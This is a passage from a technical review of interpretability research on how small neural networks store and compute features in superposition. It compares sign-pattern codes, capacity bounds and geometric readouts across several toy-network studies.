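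A raw count of codes can mislead when networks differ in size. In one comparison with a fixed number of non-zero weights, increasing the number of neurons from 16 to 32 raised the average number of codes from 46.3 to 97.8, while accuracy rose only from 70.7% to 73.6%. The wider network had twice as many combinations of neuron and clause in which a code could occur. The average number of codes per neuron hardly changed, rising from 2.9 to 3.1.

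### Four ones in a row

Adler and colleagues also applied the approach to a problem whose features overlap. A network with 128 hidden neurons must decide whether a string of 128 bits contains four ones in a row. Such a run could start at any of 125 positions, so the layer has about as many features as neurons. Most bits belong to four features. Bit 10, for example, belongs to the runs that start at bits 7, 8, 9 and 10.

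This breaks the assumption behind pairing. If training gave each run its own code, the column for bit 10 would most resemble the column for bit 11, because the two bits share three features. The columns for bits 12 and 13 would be progressively less similar. Correlating columns would produce a chain of similar neighbours with no boundaries between clauses. The chain might reveal the order of the bits, but a researcher would have to find the length of the runs another way.

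Once the features are listed, their codes can be read from the weights. On average, each feature had 12.77 coding neurons, and two codes shared 2.35 neurons. One feature therefore activates about 18% of another's code, which leaves a wide gap in activation between the codes of present and absent features, at least when few features are present at once. Codes of this size placed at random among all 128 neurons would share only 1.27 on average, so the observed overlap does not prove that training kept the codes apart. Randomly placed codes would share 2.35 neurons if only about 69 were available, which is plausible because negative witnesses don't belong to these codes.

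The researchers then tested whether the codes were good enough to read the network's state. Their decoder uses the codes and the hidden activations on one input to identify which runs of four the input contains. It found the exact matches in 82.63% of cases. The decoder's task is harder than the network's because it has to locate the runs rather than just output yes or no. Five ones in a row contain two runs whose codes share three of their four bits, so the decoder could plausibly find one run too many or too few.

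On the yes/no question the decoder did clearly worse than the network.

| | First error rate | Second error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 6.82% | 7.66% |
| Network | 0.71% | 1.65% |

The decoder's error rates are almost ten times and almost five times the network's. The network's output neuron applies only a weighted sum and a cut-off to the same 128 activations, so the activations must contain information that the decoder doesn't use. The most likely sources are the negative witnesses and the exact sizes of the outgoing weights, neither of which appears in a list of coding neurons. The codes explain most of this network's answers, but the decoder's higher error rates show that the explanation is incomplete.

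Decoding a feature from a network also doesn't prove that the network learned the feature or uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that, without any training, suitable random layers let the AND of every pair of inputs be read from their activations, using a readout built from the signs of the weights. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons. The result concerns pairs and leaves out logarithmic factors, so it doesn't predict a score for runs of four in 128 neurons. The natural comparison would be to run the same decoder on an untrained network of the same size.

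In a two-layer network, the output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, so their outgoing weights show directly that the output depends on them. A neuron's outgoing weights don't show this directly in a deep network, because many later layers are between the neuron and the output.

### When the inputs are mixed

All of these methods require each column of the weight matrix to belong to one variable, which is rarely true deeper in a network. To imitate a deeper layer, Adler and colleagues put a linear embedding C0 in front of the first layer, W1, so that W1 receives C0x instead of x.

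One kind of embedding they used is a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to one another. With four variables, it can produce these inputs:

y1 = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4

y2 = x1 − x2 + x3 − x4

y3 = x1 + x2 − x3 − x4

y4 = x1 − x2 − x3 + x4

The three-neuron layer from the start can do exactly the same calculation on these inputs if its weights change. Neuron A has to compute x1 + x2, which is (y1 + y3)/2.

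| Neuron | Weights from y1 to y4 (W1) | Weights from x1 to x4 (W1C0) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2, 0, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| B | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| C | 1/2, 0, −1/2, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The codes {A, B} and {B, C} are visible in the last column but not in the middle one, where y1 has positive weights into all three neurons and y3 has a positive weight into A and a negative weight into C. In a larger layer, each weight in W1 sums positive and negative contributions from all the variables, so the matrix looks like noise. Multiplying W1 by C0 undoes this mixing. Each entry of the product adds up every path from one variable to one neuron.

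Bebchuk and Shavit used the same arrangement with a Hadamard matrix, a random matrix and a learned embedding. In one run, which reached 97.8% accuracy, neither W1 nor C0 had any visible structure, but their product, with its columns sorted by clause, had 4P patterns on the positive witnesses and 3N1P patterns on the negative ones. When they kept only the largest quarter of the weights in W1, several codes disappeared from the product and accuracy fell to 72.5%. Weights in W1 that look too small to matter can therefore be part of a code.

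Two consecutive linear maps are equivalent to one, so the network with the embedding computes the same thing as a network without it whose weights are W1C0. The experiment is good evidence that training produces codes even when it has to undo a mixture first. But the setup is easier than real deeper layers, because the researchers know C0 and can multiply by it, and no ReLU comes between C0 and W1.

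Knowing the embedding also mattered for earlier results. Adler and colleagues made most of their pattern counts on networks with a known Hadamard embedding, so those counts come from W1C0 rather than from the trained weight matrix itself.

### Splitting a weight matrix in two

For layers without a known embedding, Adler and colleagues propose that the weight matrix is a product,

W = CD.

The matrix D separates the mixed inputs into features, and C sends each feature to the neurons in its code. In the example above, C is the table's last column and D is the inverse of the Hadamard matrix. If researchers could find the two factors, they could read the codes from the signs of C in any layer.

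The trouble is that W doesn't determine them. For any invertible matrix M,

CD = (CM)(M⁻¹D),

so every factorization leads to endless others, and most of them have no recognizable codes. A researcher would need some way to prefer the right one. Asking for a C with as many zeros as possible sounds sensible, since each feature should reach only some of the neurons, but it picks a useless answer. Setting D equal to W and C equal to the identity matrix gives every neuron one feature of its own, namely whatever the neuron already responds to. No other C without empty rows has fewer non-zero entries, and it explains nothing.

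A second difficulty appears when the inputs hold more features than dimensions. In the earlier example of three colours at 120 degrees, a neuron that should detect red and green together would ideally have weights of (1, 1, 0) from red, green and blue. No weights on the two coordinates can produce this, because the three colour directions add up to zero, so the neuron's weights from the three colours must too. The closest match in direction is (1/2, 1/2, −1), which comes from weights of 1/2 and √3/2 on the coordinates. A sign reading would then suggest that the neuron tests for the absence of blue, when the weight from blue is negative only because the colours share two dimensions. Elsewhere a ReLU can remove such interference, but W is a single linear step with no ReLU between D and C. Bebchuk and Shavit avoid the problem by using a square embedding, with as many dimensions as variables.

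One could try to work forwards from the input, where the variables are known, using the features found in each layer to unmix the next. For the small layer, this would mean multiplying the next layer's weights by the directions of the small layer's two features. But a description in terms of those two features omits the interference at neuron B when x1 and x3 are true, which the next layer still receives. Omitted interference of this kind would probably accumulate with depth.

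Adler and colleagues therefore suggest using a sparse autoencoder. Bebchuk and Shavit propose that its decoder take the place of C0. A researcher would train the autoencoder on the inputs to a layer, multiply the layer's weights by the decoder's directions, and look for codes in the product. This plan is reasonable, but it requires activations and a second trained network, and the original method is distinctive because it needs neither. Any mistakes in the autoencoder's dictionary would also carry over, and wrong directions would scramble the codes just as a wrong M does.

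*Circuit Insights* (2025) multiplies out the weights between learned features in language models and finds that many of the strongest connections are meaningful. For one feature in layer 20, though, the words with the strongest weights into it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which had no relation to when it was active. In practice, it was activated by a feature in an earlier layer, to which it had a very strong connection. To tell the useful connection from the useless ones, *Circuit Insights* compared the weights with a circuit traced on an actual prompt.

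*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) learns features and components of the weight matrix together, using one sparse set of values both as features of the activations and as switches for the components. It recovered components for familiar operations without any examples of known circuits. One such operation is induction, in which a model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. This method addresses the same gap as D, but its components are pieces of a weight matrix rather than sets of neurons.

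### How static the method is

*Toy Models of Combinatorial Interpretability* calls the method static, meaning that it uses only the weights, but this is true of only some of the results.

| Result | What the researchers had to know | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing variables by column correlation | which column belongs to which variable | no |
| Counting sign patterns | the formula and, for most counts, the embedding | no |
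| Codes for four ones in a row | the list of possible runs | no |
| Decoder for four ones in a row | the codes | yes |
| Codes behind an embedding | the embedding, and the formula for sorting | no |
| Proposed method for deeper layers | no features in advance | yes, to train the autoencoder |

The description is accurate for the codes, which come from the weights in every experiment so far. Only column correlation also discovers the features, which it does for clauses that share no variables, in a layer whose inputs are the variables. The other static results start from a formula or a list of features and confirm that the weights contain a code for each feature.

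## How many features fit

Claims about how many features a layer can hold refer to three different quantities: the number it can store, the number a later layer can read back, and the number it can compute. A layer can store a feature if it has a direction or code for it that differs enough from the others. Whether a later layer can read the feature back also depends on how many other features are active, and on whether that layer must recover the feature's value or only detect its presence. Computing a feature means producing it from other features, so the weights must specify which ones to combine. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, while the number it can compute grows roughly with the square of its width.

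### Storing features

A coin-tossing argument shows why storage is cheap. Give each feature a direction in d dimensions whose coordinates are all +1/√d or −1/√d, with the signs chosen at random. The cosine between two such directions is then an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, its size exceeds μ with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). F features form fewer than F²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than μ is below F²·e^(−dμ²/2). When that number is less than 1, some choice of signs has no such pair. A layer therefore has room for at least

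e^(dμ²/4)

directions whose cosines all lie between −μ and μ.

With μ = 0.2, this guarantees about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, 485 million in 2,000 and 2 × 10¹⁷ in 4,000. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions. Conversely, m features need only on the order of log m dimensions. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* draws the same conclusion from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a related result in geometry. The interference floor doesn't prevent so many features from fitting, because it hardly depends on their number.

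### Values and presence

A linear readout cannot exactly recover the values of F independent features from fewer than F dimensions, because the minimum interference is above zero whenever features outnumber dimensions. This limit need not apply to correlated features, such as the words studied by Prieto and colleagues.

Deciding which features are present is easier than recovering their strengths, because a score can be wrong and still fall on the right side of a cut-off. Borobia and colleagues point out that a linear score followed by a cut-off can identify the features present without any errors. In the earlier example of three colours in two dimensions, red scores 1 alone but only 1/2 when green is also present, so the linear readout gets its strength wrong. A cut-off at 1/4 still identifies the colours correctly whenever at most two are present, each at full strength, because every colour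 that is present scores at least 1/2 and every absent one scores 0 or less. With all three present at full strength, every score is 0 and the cut-off fails. It can also fail when strengths vary. For example, green at a fifth of its full strength, next to full red, scores 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the readout misses it.

The same reasoning gives a general condition. Suppose all cosines lie between −μ and μ, and s features are present, each with value 1. A present feature scores at least 1 − (s − 1)μ and an absent one at most sμ, so a single cut-off works for every combination if

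(2s − 1)μ < 1.

With μ = 0.2, this condition guarantees correct answers for only two active features. Ten active features need μ of about 0.05, and by the formula above, fitting 22,000 directions that close to perpendicular takes 16,000 dimensions instead of 1,000. Guaranteeing correct readout can therefore take many more dimensions than storing the features. But the condition covers the worst case, and on typical inputs much of the interference cancels.

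The required width also depends on the decoder. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that can read back every combination of active features needs a width nearly quadratic in the number active at once. Sparse optimization, which searches for a small set of features that accounts for the activation vector, can succeed with a width linear in that number, up to a logarithmic factor. A ReLU helps even in one dimension. If two features have directions 1 and −1, the activation is f₁ − f₂, and ReLU(f₁ − f₂) equals f₁ whenever f₂ is zero. As the features become rarer, the ReLU readout recovers nearly all of their variance, while the best linear readout recovers half.

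A correct cut-off still doesn't guarantee that the next layer can compute with the feature. Suppose two features each score between 0 and 0.49 when absent and between 0.51 and 1 when present. Their scores can add up to 1.02 when both are present and 1.4 when only one is, so a neuron that adds the scores can't compute the AND of the two features. Hänni and colleagues prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that when the gap between absent and present scores can be arbitrarily small, even another MLP may not make the AND separable by a cut-off. They therefore require every score to be within a small error ε of 0 or 1 on every input.

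### Computing features

Adler and Shavit's limit on computation comes from counting. In their problem, a network receives m inputs and must compute the ANDs of a list of m′ pairs, in the order listed. The architecture is the same for every list, so each list needs different weights. For example, the sixteen variables of the earlier formula can be split into eight pairs in 2,027,025 ways. An architecture that can learn any of these pairings needs at least that many settings of its weights, so the weights need at least 21 bits.

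Ordering m′ outputs in every possible way gives m′! different lists, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m′!) bits, which is roughly m′ log₂ m′. If the network has a fixed number of layers, an n × n weight matrix in each and a fixed number of bits per weight, its total number of bits is proportional to n². Since m′ log m′ can therefore be at most on the order of n², n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n pairwise ANDs.

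The proof doesn't use directions, codes or ReLUs, so the limit applies however the network does the calculation. The proof also allows for errors. If a network may be wrong on 10% of inputs, the same weights can serve two tasks only if those tasks agree on at least 80% of inputs. In that case, Adler and Shavit count only tasks that differ from one another on more than 20% of inputs. The limit does, however, depend on the order of the outputs. If order is irrelevant and the network makes no errors, specifying which half of all possible pairs to compute takes only about two bits per AND. The logarithm then disappears, but the growth is still quadratic.

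Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit, with about √m′ · log m′ neurons. The inputs arrive in superposition, each with a random code. Averaging the activations over a feature's code gives a number near 1 if the feature is present and near 0 if it is absent, because random codes share few neurons. A cut-off at 1/2 then recovers the inputs exactly. The network sends both inputs of each pair to a new code, as in the hand-built layer, and computes a soft AND there. It averages the result over that code and writes it in another random code for the next layer. Extra ReLU steps round values near 0 or 1 to exactly 0 or 1, so errors don't accumulate with depth. Inputs that belong to more than m′^(1/4) pairs would activate too many codes, so the construction handles them separately.

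This construction assumes that at most two inputs are true at once. Allowing v true inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about v·2ᵛ·log m. For ten true inputs, that factor is about 10,240·log m, so the construction is little help in understanding layers with hundreds of active features.

### All pairs at once

Hänni and colleagues studied the "universal AND" problem, in which a layer must make the AND of every pair of inputs available to a linear readout. *Compressed Computation* (2025) explains that such a layer has too few neurons to compute each AND separately, but can use the same weights for unrelated calculations if few inputs are true at once.

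The solution is the looser arrangement from the discussion of the hand-built layer, in which each neuron detects whether at least two inputs in a random subset are true. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, and each neuron receives each input with probability 0.1. The reading for "x3 and x6" is then an average over the roughly 100 neurons that receive both inputs, and only about ten of these also receive x9.

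| True inputs | Reading for "x3 and x6" |
|---|---|
| x3 and x6 | 1 |
| x3, x6 and x9 | about 1.1 |
| x3 and x9 | about 0.1 |

The same neurons give a reading for each of the 499,500 pairs. A wider layer reduces the error because each neuron can receive a smaller share of the inputs while every pair still has enough neurons in common. For a fixed error and a fixed number of true inputs, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m.

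When the inputs are themselves in superposition, the theorem requires about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. (The paper's abstract gives the weaker figure m^(2/3).) A layer of n neurons could then handle around n² inputs and n⁴ pairs. This is far more than Adler and Shavit's limit seems to permit, but the results don't conflict because they concern different tasks.

| | Adler and Shavit | Hänni and colleagues |
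|---|---|---|
| ANDs to compute | any chosen list of m′ pairs | all pairs of m inputs |
| Result | codes the next layer can use | activations from which a linear readout can recover each AND |
| Accuracy | exact in the construction | within ε |
| Neurons in one layer | between √(m′ log m′) and √m′ · log m′ | a power of log m, or about √m with inputs in superposition |

"All pairs" is a single task, so the layer's weights don't have to specify a list of pairs, and the counting argument doesn't apply. The information about which AND is which is in the readout, which has a separate row for every pair and isn't included in the neuron count.

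The advantage disappears when the results have to feed another layer. Interference could then grow exponentially with depth, so Hänni and colleagues add a layer after each step to reduce it. With these layers, a network of width d can imitate a logic circuit with about d^1.5 features at each step, which is within the quadratic limit. They cite weak evidence of such error correction in GPT-2 small, an early language model whose outputs barely change when its activations shift slightly.

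Ignoring constants, a layer of 4,000 neurons can therefore compute at most about 1.3 million chosen ANDs, while it can store at least 2 × 10¹⁷ directions whose pairwise cosines are between −0.2 and 0.2. With 1,000 neurons, the same formulas give 100,000 ANDs and 22,000 directions. The order reverses because the formulas leave out constants and the storage formula is a simple guarantee, so they describe how these numbers grow with the number of neurons, not the capacity of a particular layer.

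### Packing clauses into neurons

These bounds describe what the best possible weights can achieve. Adler and colleagues instead studied how many clauses a small network can learn through training, and explained that number by counting positive weights.

Each network had ℓ = 32 inputs, a hidden layer of j = 16, 32 or 64 neurons, and one output. The formulas contained between 2 and 64 clauses, each with four randomly chosen variables, so a variable could appear in several clauses. Half of the 20,000 training inputs made the formula true. The others included three of the four variables of some clause, so the network couldn't succeed just by detecting a nearly complete clause. For each setting, the researchers trained ten networks on different formulas.

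A clause has a coding neuron when all four of its variables have positive weights into the same positive witness. The estimate of how many such neurons each clause can have takes four steps:

1. About half of the j hidden neurons are positive witnesses, which gives j/2.
2. About half of the ℓ weights into each of them are positive, which gives jℓ/4 positive weights in total. If all the weights were positive, the neurons couldn't distinguish four variables of one clause from four variables of different clauses.
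3. Each coding neuron uses four of these weights for a clause, so there is room for jℓ/16 patterns.
4. Dividing by the k clauses gives jℓ/(16k) coding neurons per clause.

With 32 neurons, 32 inputs and 32 clauses, there are 256 positive weights into positive witnesses. They make 64 patterns, or two per clause.

| Neurons | Clauses | Estimated coding neurons per clause | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
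| 64 | 4 | 32 | 14 |
| 32 | 32 | 2 | almost exactly 2 |
| 32 | 64 | 1 | slightly more than 1 |

The 64-neuron network used fewer codes than the estimate allows, presumably because four clauses don't need 32 neurons each. In all three network sizes, training error began to rise when the number of clauses reached roughly the number of neurons. By then, the average number of coding neurons per clause had fallen to between 1.5 and 2. Error also closely followed the number of clauses with no coding neuron, although the networks tolerated a few of these. Adler and colleagues concluded that training has no fallback when the codes no longer fit.

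The match at 32 clauses is impressive for such a simple calculation, but the estimate isn't a strict limit. It assumes that each positive weight belongs to only one pattern, but the same weight can serve several clauses that share a variable. If signs were random, a clause would have all four weights positive in an average of one of every 16 positive witnesses, or j/32 in total, however many clauses there were. The estimate falls below j/32 when k exceeds 2ℓ, which is 64 here, so with more than 64 clauses a random matrix would contain more patterns than the estimated maximum. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored overlap and suggest that it explains the slight excess at 64 clauses. With two-variable clauses, overlap matters more and networks can learn many more clauses.

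The experiments also can't show whether the limit comes from the number of neurons or the number of weights. If a network needs two coding neurons per clause, error should begin at k = jℓ/32 clauses, where j is the number of neurons and ℓ is the number of inputs. That is one clause per neuron with 32 inputs and two with 64. If the number of inputs grew in proportion to the number of neurons, the limit would grow with the square of the number of neurons, as in Adler and Shavit's bound. Repeating the experiment with more inputs would test this.

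Adler and colleagues admit that these networks did not really achieve superposition, since errors began once there were more clauses than neurons. The packing experiments therefore don't test the theory in the range it was meant for. Some trained networks do compute in superposition, and the next section describes one.

### The claim about scaling laws

Adler and colleagues claim that codes explain a scaling law, a regular relation between a model's size and its error. They fixed the number of clauses at 64 and trained networks with up to 128 hidden neurons. In larger networks, error was lower and codes were more common. They propose that a larger network has room for more codes and so can compute more clauses accurately.

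This explanation is plausible for the networks they trained, but the evidence for it is thin. They didn't derive a formula that predicts the error from the number of codes, so they haven't explained the shape of the error curve. A rising number of codes is also weak evidence by itself because each extra neuron is another place where codes can occur, as in Bebchuk and Shavit's comparison of widths.

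The estimate also was not a limit in this experiment. With 32 inputs and 64 clauses, jℓ/(16k) is j/32, exactly what random signs would give. But the trained networks had about 1.7 to 2 times as many four-positive patterns as random matrices, so they seem to have far exceeded the estimate. This ratio is better evidence that training builds codes than the agreement with the estimate is, but it doesn't show that a shortage of codes causes the error. Showing that would require an experiment that changes how much room the codes have and holds other things fixed.

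### More neurons, the same number of weights

Kong and colleagues tried such an intervention in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (ICML 2026), increasing the number of neurons but not the number of non-zero weights.

They first train an ordinary network, then replace each hidden neuron with several copies. Only one copy keeps each incoming weight, and the others have a permanent zero in its place. For example, a neuron with weights (3, 1, 2, 4) might become two neurons with weights (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 4). Every copy keeps the original bias and outgoing weights. Because this adds outgoing weights, they remove the smallest weights in the network until it has as many as it did originally. They then continue training, and give the unexpanded network the same amount of extra training for comparison.

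The example from the previous section had eight neurons and eight clauses of four variables. The number of neurons was doubled in two separate ways. One kept each clause's four variables together, and the other divided the inputs at random.

| Network | Neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 78.7% |
| Random split | 16 | 88.7% |
| Split by clause | 16 | 99.4% |

The split by clause uses knowledge of the formula, so the random split is a fairer test of whether extra neurons help by themselves. It is also a hard test for codes, because when 32 inputs are divided randomly into two halves, all four variables of a clause fall into the same half only about 10% of the time. With eight original neurons, about three of the eight clauses would, on average, have no neuron that receives all their variables. Those clauses couldn't have a complete code, yet accuracy still rose by ten points.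 This weakens the claim that networks have no alternative to complete codes, although it is only one example, and the researchers trained the network for unusually long.

Kong and colleagues explain the improvement by counting collisions, cases where one neuron receives all the variables of two different clauses. In an ordinary layer, every neuron receives every input, so every pair of clauses collides at every neuron. With twice as many neurons, each receiving a random half of the inputs, the chance that a neuron receives all eight variables of two clauses is about 1/2⁸, so there are about 1/128 as many collisions. But a neuron receives all four variables of a single clause with a probability of only about 1/16, so guaranteeing that every clause keeps at least one such neuron requires considerably more than eight neurons before doubling.

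### Codes and cosines in one experiment

To measure interference in the code-based view, Kong and colleagues looked for 4P codes in the positive witnesses. For the geometric view, they measured the cosines between the neurons' weight vectors and each feature's capacity, which is the fraction of a dimension it receives, a quantity Elhage and colleagues had measured in 2022. In separate runs with eight original neurons and eight clauses, splitting by clause lowered the average cosine from 0.29 to 0.15, and splitting randomly lowered it to 0.17. Total capacity rose from 3.9 to about 7 in both cases. Across networks of different widths, larger changes in these measures went with larger gains in accuracy.

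Part of this change follows from the split itself. Copies of the same neuron share no inputs, so the cosine between them is zero. Copies of two different neurons share only some of their inputs, and a two-way split halves the average cosine before any further training. Adding neurons also raises the limit on total capacity, which can't exceed the number of neurons. The lower cosine therefore shows that the split separated the weights, but not, by itself, that training then learned cleaner features. The codes are better evidence of that, because doubling the neurons doesn't guarantee that a clause missing from the original network will gain a clear pattern.

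### Images

Kong and colleagues then applied the method to image classification, where nobody has a list of the features. The networks received pixels for FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. For the other collections below, they received vectors from CLIP, a model trained on images and text. The researchers compared random splits with splits that grouped inputs with similar weights.

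| Task | Original neurons | Original accuracy | Grouped split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 3 | 63.5% | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| FashionMNIST | 10 | 85.2% | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 32.7% | 50.8% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 3 | 38.5% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | 16 | 88.6% | 89.1% | 89.2% |

The gains are large only when the original network is very small. This fits the interference explanation, but almost any remedy for a shortage of neurons would show the same pattern. A test that varied the number of categories gives better evidence for interference. With ten original neurons, a random split raised accuracy by less than one point on 40 CIFAR-100 categories and by about six points on all 100. More categories probably require more features, so the split helped more when the same number of neurons had more features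 to represent. On the full ImageNet task with 1,000 categories, a five-layer network gained at most 1.3 points.

Grouping the inputs gave no clear advantage over dividing them at random, so the image results provide no evidence that the researchers had found the features the networks use. Grouping did help in some tests where the network also learned to process the images. In one, accuracy rose from 1% to 42.3% with grouping and to 14.9% with a random split. But guessing among 100 categories would also give 1%, so the original network had failed to learn at all, and the comparison is better evidence about training failure than about interference.

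One control experiment complicates the explanation based on collisions. Kong and colleagues gave each copy a random selection of inputs, which could overlap with those of other copies. These networks had as many neurons and weights as those produced by the main method but generally performed worse. At large expansions, they performed worse than even the original network. The researchers take this as evidence that avoiding collisions matters more than adding neurons. However, their collision estimate assumes random selections of this kind, so it predicts far fewer collisions for the control too.

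The control also discards more of what the original network learned. If two copies each keep a random half of the inputs, a quarter of the trained weights on average appear in neither copy, while the main method initially keeps every weight in one of the copies. That loss could explain the control's poorer results even if interference were the same in both. Training both kinds of network from scratch would separate the two explanations, because there would be no learned weights to lose.

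## One trained network described both ways

In Adler and colleagues' packing experiments, errors began once there were more clauses than neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute 100 functions, so it had to share neurons from the start. They explained most of its behaviour with a set of neurons for each feature and a standard geometric readout, so the same network can be described in both ways.

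The network receives 100 numbers, x1 to x100, and should output ReLU(x1) to ReLU(x100). A single neuron can compute any one of these functions. Each input is zero 98% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1, so two inputs are nonzero on average. The neurons have no bias.

### Why an earlier version failed

Braun and colleagues introduced the task in 2025. If functions don't share neurons, 50 neurons can compute half of the functions exactly and ignore the rest, which gives an average squared error of 0.083 per active feature. Their network reached about 0.06, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

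But the network had a residual connection, a path that carries the input straight to the output. It also wrote the inputs along 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions. The cosine between two such directions is typically about 0.03 in magnitude, so the residual path carried a little of each input into every other output. To match the targets, the neurons had to produce ReLU(x1), ReLU(x2) and so on, plus a correction for this mixing.

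Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) separated the two parts of the task in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*. They found that the network's advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it.

A smaller case shows how an extra requirement can make the task easier. Suppose there are two inputs and one neuron, and one input is 1 while the other is 0. The neuron can serve x1 alone, or it can compute ReLU(x1 + x2) and write the same amount to both outputs. The best amount to write is 1/2, which makes each output wrong by 1/2, so the squared errors add up to 1/2. If the neuron serves only x1, the squared error is 0 when x1 is active and 1 when x2 is active, which also averages 1/2.

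Now suppose each output should also contain 0.2 times the other input. The targets are then 1 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0, and a shared neuron that writes 0.6 to both outputs comes closer to them.

| Average error | Neuron for x1 only | Shared neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, no mixing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Squared, with mixing | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Fourth power, no mixing | 0.50 | 0.125 |

With mixing, the shared neuron has the lower error even though it can't tell the two inputs apart.

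Removing the residual connection eliminates the mixing, but this was not enough to make the network share its neurons usefully. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained the modified network on squared error, it learned only half of the functions.

The tie in the first row of the table explains why, and it also holds for 100 inputs. Suppose one input is 1 and the others are 0. The correct outputs for the 100 possible cases form a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The network's outputs all pass through 50 neurons, so they form a matrix of rank at most 50. No matrix of that rank has a total squared error below 50, or 1/2 per case, and a network that ignores half of the functions achieves this. So sharing neurons can't reduce the squared error on such inputs. The interference floor comes from the same limit on rank.

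### Penalizing large errors more heavily

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained the network on the fourth power of the error. An error of 1 now counts sixteen times as much as an error of 1/2, instead of four times. In the two-input example, this makes sharing four times better than serving one input alone.

The 50-neuron network now learned all 100 functions about equally well. The researchers measured evenness by dividing the standard deviation of the features' errors by their mean. A network that computes half of the functions perfectly and misses the others equally would score 1. Training on squared error gave 0.999, while the exponents 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 all gave between 0.028 and 0.046, so the improvement does not depend on using exactly 4.

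Ignoring half of the functions is about 28 times worse than the trained solution when measured by the fourth power of the error, but better when measured by squared error. When Borobia and colleagues repeated both kinds of training with inputs that were active 1% of the time, the mean squared error was 0.00119 after training on the fourth power and 0.00083 after training on the square. Sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. The claim that 50 neurons compute 100 functions therefore depends on accepting a small error in each, which is reasonable if the next step only applies a cut-off but less so if it requires exact values.

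### The network as a set of codes

The weights from the inputs to the neurons fall into two groups, one averaging 0.34 (standard deviation 0.06) and the other −0.02 (standard deviation 0.01). The large weights give each feature a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of ten to twelve features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim separated the groups with a cut-off at 0.05, but the signs of the weights would give nearly the same codes.

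When x3 is 1 and every other input is 0, the neurons in x3's code have activations of about 0.34. The other neurons receive about −0.02, which the ReLU replaces with zero. When x3 is 0.5, the activations in its code are about half as large. When x3 is −1, the neurons in its code are inactive and the other neurons receive about 0.02 each, so the output stays close to zero.

Using several neurons for each feature limits the interference when two features share a neuron. Suppose x3 is 1, x7 is −1 and their codes share one neuron. The two inputs roughly cancel at that neuron, but x3's code still includes four to six others.

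To test whether the codes identify the features, the researchers moved the activations that one feature produced on its own code to the neurons of another feature's code. The output weights then gave the second feature the highest output. The researchers tested only pairs of features whose codes had the same number of neurons, and this happened for every pair. Which neurons are active therefore determines the feature, while the size of their activations determines the amount.

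A perfect score on this swap test is less surprising than it sounds, because the weights within a code are all of similar size and most pairs of codes share few or no neurons. Almost any positive activations on a feature's code would therefore probably favour that feature's output. But the test does rule out a network in which the feature's identity depends on fine differences between activations. The networks that add on a circle work that way, because the same active neurons can give different sums when their activations change.

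This is good evidence for the code view's account of storage and readout, and it comes from a network with twice as many features as neurons. It does not fully test feature channel coding, which is about combining several inputs, because each function here takes only one.

### The network as an arrangement of directions

The geometric description starts with the output weights, which are almost exactly a multiple of the pseudoinverse of the input weights. A pseudoinverse is the matrix that comes closest to undoing another matrix when it can't be undone exactly, as when 100 values pass through 50 neurons. If each matrix is treated as one long vector, the cosine between the output weights and the pseudoinverse is 0.996.

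Replacing the trained output weights with the scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by 15%. Most of this increase arose because the input weights had adapted to slightly different output weights. When the researchers imposed the pseudoinverse from the start of training, the loss was only 5% higher than in the unrestricted network.

Geometry also explains what the small negative weights do, which a list of codes leaves out. In a simplified example, two features have codes of six neurons each, and every weight is exactly 0.34 or −0.02.

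| Neurons shared | Cosine between codes | Cosine between weight vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Codes written as 0s and 1s can't have a negative cosine, so any overlap between them adds positive interference. The negative weights lower all the cosines. The most common pairs, those that share no neuron or only one, then have small cosines, negative if they share none and positive if they share one. In the 50-neuron networks that Borobia and colleagues trained on the fourth power, the lowest average squared interference that a linear readout could achieve was within 0.1% of the floor.

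Interference also explains why the outputs are too small. When one feature is active, its output is about 0.81 times the correct value. Shrinking the outputs makes the active one less accurate but reduces the false signals in the other 99.

A rough calculation gives almost the same number. Suppose an active feature with value 1 has an output of s and adds rs to each of n other outputs. The total fourth-power error is

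(1 − s)⁴ + n(rs)⁴,

which is smallest when s = 1/(1 + (nr⁴)^(1/3)). An average code has 5.5 neurons, and each of them belongs to about ten other codes, so n is about 54 if no two codes share more than one neuron. A shared neuron would pass on a fraction 1/5.5, or 0.18, of the signal. If the output weights have the same pattern as the input weights, the negative ones reduce this to about 0.13. The formula then gives s = 0.80. With squared errors, the same values of n and r would give an s of about a half, the same compromise as in the two-input example.

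### Three numbers and a code

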